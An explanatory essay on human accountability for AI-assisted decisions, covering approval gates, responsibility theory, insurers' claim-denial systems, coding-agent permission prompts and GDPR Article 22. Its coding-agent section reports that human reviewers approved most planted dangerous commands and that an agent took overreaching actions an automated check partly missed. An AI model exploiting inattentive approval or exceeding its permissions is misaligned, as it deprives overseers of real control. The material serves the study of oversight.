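# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions: approval gates, explanations, uncertainty markers and analyst feedback

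## What it means to be accountable for a decision made with AI assistance

Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions concerns people who review an AI system's recommendations and sign the result. Banks employ them to investigate suspicious payments, insurers to examine claims, hospitals to read scans, and security teams to watch for intruders. Whatever their profession, an analyst is the person who reviews a case and signs its disposition, which is the recorded outcome, such as close, escalate, report, approve or deny. Whether a person actually made the decision depends on what the analyst knew, could do and had time for, though organisations tend to treat the signature as proof that someone did.

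### One alert from detection to audit

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, receive "impossible traveller" alerts when a single account logs in from two distant places too close together in time for anyone to have made the journey. The cause can be a thief with a stolen password or an employee whose connection runs through a foreign server. The detection rule raises the same alert in both cases, so somebody has to find out which it is. Analysts call this sorting triage, and they call a harmless alert a false positive. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees reported already using a language model to triage impossible traveller alerts.

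Suppose such an assistant reads the login history and recommends closing the alert. The screen shows an explanation, meaning whatever the system presents as its reasons, which here is that the employee has used the same foreign server eleven times this year. It also shows an uncertainty marker, a sign of how likely the AI is to be wrong, such as "96% confident". How far the analyst should trust that figure depends on calibration, the agreement between the AI's stated confidence and how often it is right. The alert is now at an approval gate, which the process cannot pass until a named person approves. The analyst may approve the closure or enter an override, a decision that differs from the recommendation. Here the analyst approves, and the system stores a name, a time and the word "closed". If the company later uses that entry to adjust the assistant, the entry becomes analyst feedback.

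Four months later an investigator traces a data theft to the same account. An auditor finds the entry and wants to know why the analyst closed the alert, and whether the gate was a real control, meaning a check that the organisation relies on to prevent or detect error and can show to an auditor. An analyst who compared the login with the eleven earlier ones and looked at which device made it can explain the decision, even if the conclusion was wrong, while an analyst who clicked after seeing "96%" can only cite the assistant's output.

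Thurner's team interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. Their concern had shifted from false positives, the traditional burden of the job, to attacks that analysts would miss by relying too heavily on the model. These are volunteers' perceptions, some based on models now well out of date, and they do not measure how often analysts miss attacks. Not everyone wanted more human review. One analyst argued that delay is the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

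### Accountability, causation and liability

The auditor's questions fit a definition that the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their actions, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European Union officials in mind, but the forum can be any superior, court, audit office or professional tribunal. The forum need not impose consequences, and they need not be formal penalties, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

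Bovens deliberately kept the definition narrow. It excludes transparency, since a company can store every click and still have no forum that examines them. It also excludes much of what organisations call control, because orders, budgets and incentives steer conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. An approval gate is a control in this sense. It works before the closure takes effect, whereas accountability happens basically after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also holds. The two are connected, because people who expect questions later often act differently now. But an organisation with a gate at every step still has no accountability if nobody ever asks people to justify their decisions.

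Causal responsibility concerns who or what brought an outcome about. The analyst who clicked, the engineers who built the assistant, whoever wrote the detection rule and the manager who decided how many alerts one person should handle all contributed to the missed theft. Bovens calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many contributors the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a body, the person at the top, any member it picks, or each individual according to his or her actual contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. A signature makes it look easy because it identifies a person, but it doesn't show how much that person contributed.

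Legal liability, finally, determines who must pay or be punished under the law. Strict liability, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company may therefore owe compensation for a theft that no analyst could have spotted. An analyst may also have to justify a careless closure to a supervisor even though it harmed nobody. Legislators have also written tests of when a human counts as having decided, and these may not match Bovens's definition.

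### The responsibility gap and a reply to it

Accountability assumes that somebody can fairly answer for the outcome. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with machines that learn, sometimes nobody can. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. The user is therefore responsible if a properly used candle burns a house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

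Learning machines upset this division. Engineers cannot read what a neural network has stored the way they can read a list of rules, and a machine that keeps learning in use will make errors as part of learning. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator could not have prevented it. Matthias calls this growing class of cases the responsibility gap. His point about opacity still applies to an assistant whose model stays fixed between releases, though his point about learning in use applies less well.

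In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the seemingly obvious remedy of expert sign-off. The example there was a program for finding lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. Matthias reasoned that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. Many organisations have since bought the machine and kept the expert, largely because one expert can then get through far more cases. This raises the objection in a new form, because the expert is present but may not have enough time to check anything.

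Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the philosophers who have answered Matthias into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies the gap and argues that there is an abundance of responsible people. On Kiener's view, people are morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The model case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but the parents may demand an account, and the driver would wrong them by dismissing the death as bad luck.

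Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software mistakes a brief clearing for a safe road and speeds the car up, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither factor alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and adding a tester or a regulator to the chain would make more people answerable without excusing either of them. By the same reasoning, the analyst, the vendor's engineers and the manager who set the workload all owe an explanation for the missed theft.

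Matthias and Kiener disagree largely because they mean different things by responsibility. Matthias asks whom society can justly hold responsible for a machine's actions, and treats control as a condition. Kiener asks who owes an explanation, and holds that causing harm while under a duty of care is enough. It may be that nobody deserves blame for the missed theft but six people should still explain themselves. Kiener argues that this view best explains cases like the lorry driver's but concedes that the argument is not conclusive, and other philosophers deny that the blameless driver is answerable at all. An explanation as brief as "I did my best, but I failed" may also satisfy Kiener's condition, though an auditor would want more. Still, on Kiener's view, a vendor or manager cannot escape questions by pointing out that somebody else signed.

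### Moral crumple zones

In practice, the person who signed off on a decision is often the only one asked to answer for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

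Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also tolerated a clogged pipe for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish finds the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Days after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

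Aviation offers the closest parallel to an approval gate. Elish explains that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Formally, then, only the pilot can fail. A contract that describes an AI assistant's output as mere advice has much the same effect, because it makes every wrong closure an analyst's error.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about who wins in court. The evidence is a handful of famous accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, is an exception to the pattern because the press blamed the computer. The facts had come out slowly, and investigators had already found the software fault by the time the press covered the accidents.

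### Meaningful human control

A person in a crumple zone is blamed for an outcome they had little control over, which raises the question of how much control would justify the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed an answer for autonomous weapons and meant it to apply more widely. They observe that being "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

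Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would change if either did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well until someone noticed that most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and that the program was recognising the snow. An assistant that closes alerts because the server looks familiar has the same weakness, since a thief can use a familiar server. The test is whether the assistant and the analyst together would have kept the alert open if the login had been a thief's. An analyst who checks the device can ensure that they would, but if the analyst approves every closure, the outcome depends on the assistant alone.

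Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for it, and commanders who know that they must answer for it but overrate the weapon. No one in this case has both kinds of understanding, which leaves a gap in responsibility. The same gap could arise in an office where a vendor knows how often its assistant misses an attack but the analyst using it has never seen the figure.

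### Five working conditions

Recent work on oversight turns these ideas into workplace requirements. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier research to list four things an effective overseer needs, which are the power to intervene, access to the necessary knowledge, self-control (which a tired overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, calls approval "largely formal" when the reviewer lacks adequate evidence, the time to weigh it, or the power to intervene and change the outcome. Combined with Bovens's definition, these requirements yield five conditions for an analyst to be accountable in practice.

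- Knowledge of the case. The analyst can see the evidence itself as well as the assistant's summary of it, and knows roughly how and how often the assistant fails. Without this there is nothing to explain to a forum, and tracing fails.
- Independent judgement. The analyst forms a view that could have come out differently from the recommendation. Bovens's actor justifies his or her own conduct, and repeating the assistant's reasons does not do that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having reviewers judge a case before they see the recommendation.
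- Authority to refuse. An override takes effect and does not damage the analyst's career. A right to override means little to someone whose manager counts closed cases per hour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accordingly counts the effort and the economic or reputational cost of an intervention when judging whether it is feasible.
- Time. The analyst has long enough to read the evidence and is fit to take it in.
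- A truthful record. The entry shows what the analyst saw, did and concluded, including the reasons for agreeing. If the system writes "reviewed" after a three-second click, the forum starts from a false account.

The list does not include motivation, which an organisation cannot create directly. It can, however, weaken motivation through the other conditions, for instance by setting targets that penalise slow work. Knowing that someone may ask questions later should help people stay motivated.

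### A day of 1,000 alerts

When these conditions fail, the result can be automation bias, overreliance or underreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. An analyst may miss an attack, for example, by not looking where the assistant flagged nothing. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Overreliance does not prove automation bias, because a careful analyst would also follow wrong advice to close an alert if no other evidence pointed to an attack.

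Imagine a team that receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are genuine attacks. The assistant sorts them as follows.

| Assistant's recommendation | Genuine | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 2 | 898 | 900 |
| Escalate | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An analyst who approves all 900 closures without reading them is right 898 times, or 99.8% of the time, but catches neither of the two attacks the assistant missed. A colleague who reads every case, finds both attacks and escalates nine harmless alerts to be safe is right 891 times, or 99.0% of the time. Those nine escalations are underreliance, a side effect of a review that found both attacks. The inattentive analyst agrees with the assistant 100% of the time and the careful one 98.8%, so a manager who ranked them by accuracy or agreement would put the inattentive one first. Even a flawless reviewer would score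 only 0.2 percentage points higher on accuracy than the analyst who read nothing. Managers can't use accuracy or agreement rates to distinguish careful analysts from inattentive ones, because only one closure in 450 is a mistake.

The share of missed attacks that each analyst catches does distinguish them, since one catches neither of the two and the other catches both. But the team can calculate this share only after discovering the attacks some other way, or by adding seeded cases (test cases with known answers) to the ordinary queue.

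Time is the other difficulty. At 30 seconds each, the 900 closures take 7.5 hours. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves half an hour for the 100 escalations, or 18 seconds each, though they contain nearly all the attacks. If a proper review takes five minutes, the closures alone take 75 hours and require ten people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes review at such volumes as degrading into rubber-stamping.

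A team that cannot hire ten people could instead let the assistant close alerts by itself and have one analyst spend five minutes on each of 90 alerts chosen at random from the 900. That also takes 7.5 hours. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who monitors a system and can step in may provide better oversight than one who perfunctorily approves every output. If five minutes is enough to recognise an attack, the analyst will catch one that the assistant missed about every five working days, while a person who approves all 900 unread will catch none. The record would then show that a machine closed 810 alerts and a person judged 90.

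## Approval at high volume: insurance denials and coding agents

Real approval gates have run at far higher volumes than the imaginary team's 1,000 alerts a day. Journalists and lawsuits have revealed a good deal about one, a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to refuse small claims. Another is the permission prompt in AI coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Companies that make these agents have published figures on how people answer the prompts, and some now let software answer most of them.

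### Cigna's PxDx list

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on Cigna's internal records, that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

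PxDx is short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses that justified each one. If a patient's diagnosis did not match the list, software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who saw no patient file. The medical directors rejected claims in batches with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". PxDx is a lookup table more than a decade old and far simpler than a modern AI model, but a medical director would be in the same position if a language model had picked out the claims.

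Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. At five minutes per claim, the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped design the system, said reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors.

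An ordinary review of each claim would also have cost more than it saved. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review could cost.

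Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. On this view, Cigna made the medical judgement when it decided what belonged on the list, and each denial only applied the list. An insurer could defend such a list openly, and the people who approved it could answer for it. But the denial letters named a medical director who had made no judgement about the patient, so the record attributed each denial to that director's sign-off instead of to the people who decided what belonged on the list.

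Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In court, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works.

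The leaked figures show how fast the doctors signed, but not how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals can't show that either, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have documented. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the blood test, and Cigna paid.

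### The lawsuits and California's SB 1120

UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, faces similar accusations over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. According to Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026), the software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. Potter, a former Cigna executive who became a critic of the industry, adds that naviHealth set staff a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction, and that those who missed it risked discipline. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours.

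The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Successful appeals would account for about 18 of every 10,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for denials that weren't appealed.

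Both lawsuits have survived motions to dismiss, partly because of what the insurers had promised. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the suit against Cigna. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) went ahead because Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In Minnesota, a judge let contract claims against UnitedHealth proceed because its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A ruling on these grounds would show whether each company kept its promises, but it might not establish how much attention doctors in general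 must give a case before signing off on it.

The Minnesota case could still reveal much about how such a gate works internally. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and who sits on its internal AI Review Board. It may withhold the source code. UnitedHealth objected that some of the plaintiffs' requests for information rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions, and the magistrate judge left that dispute for later. The company also told the court that thousands of employees are involved in ending coverage.

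Neither case has reached trial. In the Cigna case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a whole class of patients, with written arguments running into February 2027. One plaintiff withdrew in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two, and both sides asked for a longer schedule in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In the UnitedHealth case in Minnesota, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the equivalent request and a trial-ready date in early December 2027. These dates may also change, because on 1 September, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the same judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and told the parties to propose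 new deadlines.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law also covers reviews after treatment, the kind Cigna used PxDx for.

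A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have considered 50 clinical histories, so SB 1120 rules out the practice the former Cigna doctors described. But it sets no minimum time, and a doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds would be a harder case. European law has its own tests for distinguishing real from token involvement. SB 1120 also has limited reach because federal law largely blocks states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves or Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older and disabled Americans in which UnitedHealth uses nH Predict.

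### Permission prompts in coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask the developer for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work.

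An approval rate does not show how carefully people read the prompts, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

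Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, so human approval added almost nothing to the automated check in this test.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where an approved command could not damage anything they cared about. A developer looking after a company's customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but it conceded in the earlier post that its automated check missed 17% of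 a small set of real overreaching actions, and that the change was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent returns to manual approval after too many blocks. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

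Many developers had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

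That interpretation is plausible, but not all interruptions are acts of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. People who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. The figures suggest that experienced users remain active, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions those users stop.

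Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against repeated approval more generally in a June 2026 interview with The Register, which The Next Web summarises in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared reviewers to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually misses a real emergency. People who must keep approving an agent's actions start well, he said, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes another coding agent, likewise write that people stop reading carefully after enough approval prompts.

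Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, not that Eric acted. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible if it causes an outage. This log is more accurate than one showing that Eric approved a command he never read. But holding Eric responsible could place him in Elish's moral crumple zone, unless he knows how the agent fails and has the power to limit what it can do.

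According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an incident that lost customer orders. This need not contradict Brandwine, because a senior engineer who examines a finished change can see what it is meant to do and makes far fewer decisions than someone approving every command.

### Why approval gates decay

High volume makes approval gates less effective, even when reviewers start out careful. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes ten seconds. A developer would spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command found, and would approve all the others. Skimming is then fairly reasonable for someone with work to finish, even if the company would pay for three hours of reading to save its database.

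Rare errors are also harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It occurs partly because people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner, often in less time than it typically takes to find a target.

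Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect nearly disappeared when volunteers could take back their last answer. Many of the misses had apparently been hasty keypresses. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct mistakes, so letting reviewers undo an approval may not be enough. Radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers there, against 12% when half the images in a session showed cancer. These percentages don't apply to reading commands or claims, which is a different task from searching images, but a reviewer who almost never finds a problem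 has the same reason to stop early.

Approving also usually takes less effort than refusing. A Cigna doctor could accept 50 proposed denials with one click, but to disagree with one, the doctor would have had to find the patient's file and argue for payment. A developer can approve a command with a keystroke, but refusing it interrupts the work and means finding another way to proceed. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

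This difference in effort may partly explain why developers reject 39% of plans. Plans arrive less often, and rejecting one early saves work later. Developers also have more to disagree with in a plan, because two sensible people may want to build the same program differently. Attention therefore can't explain the whole gap between 39% and 3%, but the gap shows that the same people will refuse a proposal when they have a reason to read it.

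Output targets put reviewers at a personal disadvantage if they refuse to approve the software's answer. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened files would have ranked lower, whatever the files contained. The naviHealth target went further by tying staff to nH Predict's answer, so a case worker who did the job properly would have missed the target if that meant disagreeing with the software too often.

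### Measuring whether a gate works

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, since most systems already record it. An average of 1.2 seconds is enough to show that nearly all the claims went unread, but not that every claim did, because a doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every 100 and no time on the rest would have the same average. Managers therefore need to see how the times vary, and especially whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases. Long times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else.

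Override rates, like the agreement rates in the 1,000-alert example, are little help in judging whether reviewers catch bad proposals when those proposals are rare. Ordinary refusals, such as a developer preferring another method, can outnumber refusals of bad proposals. A minimum override rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless proposals at random.

Seeded cases measure how often a reviewer stops a bad proposal. Airports have used them for decades in a technique called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the item, the software reveals that it was fictional, and the screener examines the real bag again. If the screener misses it, the software still reveals it and records the miss. Supervisors know how many fictional threats each screener saw, so they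 can calculate a detection rate without relying on real threats.

The inserted threats also make threats less rare, which should partly counteract the prevalence effect. But the reliability of the detection rate depends on the image library, because screeners come to recognise pictures that appear too often, and a new kind of weapon may look nothing like the old ones. The method also tests only how well people read images. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches by hand.

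Small samples also make it hard to judge individuals. A screener who catches 16 of 20 fictional threats in a month has a detection rate of 80%, but the margin of error runs from about 56% to 94%. A mediocre screener and an excellent one could easily swap ranks the next month. An organisation can judge a whole team this way fairly quickly, but it needs many months of results to judge an individual.

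An insurer could use the same method by adding invented claims that don't match the list but that the patient's file plainly justifies, such as a first vitamin D test for someone with bone pain, and removing them before any letter went out. A doctor who never opened a file would deny all of them. Anthropic's experiment used essentially this design, and a company could repeat it with its own developers as long as the dangerous command was only displayed, never run.

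A high approval rate may mean that reviewers have stopped reading or simply that the proposals were good. Seeded cases can also help distinguish these explanations, because they predict different results. So can a second review, in which someone who has not seen the first decision examines a random sample of approved cases, much as a bank can sample closed alerts.

| Check | Good proposals, attentive reviewers | Reviewers who have stopped reading |
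|---|---|---|
| Seeded bad proposals | Reviewers refuse most of them | Reviewers approve most of them |
| Approval rate after the AI gets worse | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Time on difficult cases | Longer than on easy ones | About the same |
| Second review of approved cases | Finds few errors | Finds errors about as often as the AI makes them |

A high approval rate can reflect both good proposals and inattentive reviewers, and for Claude Code it probably does. Anthropic notes that most permission prompts are likely to concern safe, routine commands, which would justify a high approval rate, but its testers also approved most of the dangerous ones. A second review alone would miss this inattention, because if the agent rarely made errors, the review would find few of them whether or not the first reviewers were careful. When the proposals are good but reviewers miss errors planted to test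 them, the low error rate is due to the AI, and an organisation that cites the approvals as a control is relying on a check that will not catch the next failure.

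## When the law counts a human as having decided

California's SB 1120 governs one kind of decision in one industry. European law has had a broader rule since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. The GDPR places extra duties on an organisation that lets software alone make an important decision about someone, and most of these duties do not apply if a person made the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to present their analysts as the ones who decide, and regulators and judges have had to work out when the analysts actually do.

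### Token gestures and Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is an online lender's automatic refusal of credit. The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

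Regulators rejected early on a literal reading of "solely" that would let a company escape Article 22 by paying someone to press a button. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must play an active part that is more than "a token gesture", have the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation, and weigh it up instead of routinely applying it. The board sets a similar standard for reviews that people request after a decision. The reviewer must have the "authority and capability to change the decision", as the ICO noted in another post.

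In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that employees in a risk team had reviewed the cases. The judges were not persuaded that the employees had any real influence and described their part as not much more than symbolic.

Article 22 protects only the person a decision is about, so it covers only part of an analyst's work. Closing the impossible traveller alert changes nothing for the employee whose account triggered it, and people whose data is then stolen can't use Article 22 to challenge the closure. Blocking someone, however, can be a significant decision. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a bank account frozen on suspicion of fraud.

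### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

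The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

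The judges considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. First, there must be a decision, a word they read broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that software produced the score. Third, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank almost always refuses the loan when a consumer's score is too low.

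They also wanted to close a gap. If the score were only preparation and the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information required for Article 22 decisions. The bank might have to, but banks generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The ruling makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court, which had serious doubts, had to determine whether German law provided a valid exception.

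The ruling shifts the focus from the bank's staff to the agency. The CJEU considered how strongly the score determined the result, not how long anyone at the bank had spent on OQ's application. The score's influence is easier to observe than staff attention but, like the agreement rates in the 1,000-alert example, it can't distinguish careful loan officers from inattentive ones. The judges also did not say what percentage of refusals would count as drawing strongly on the score.

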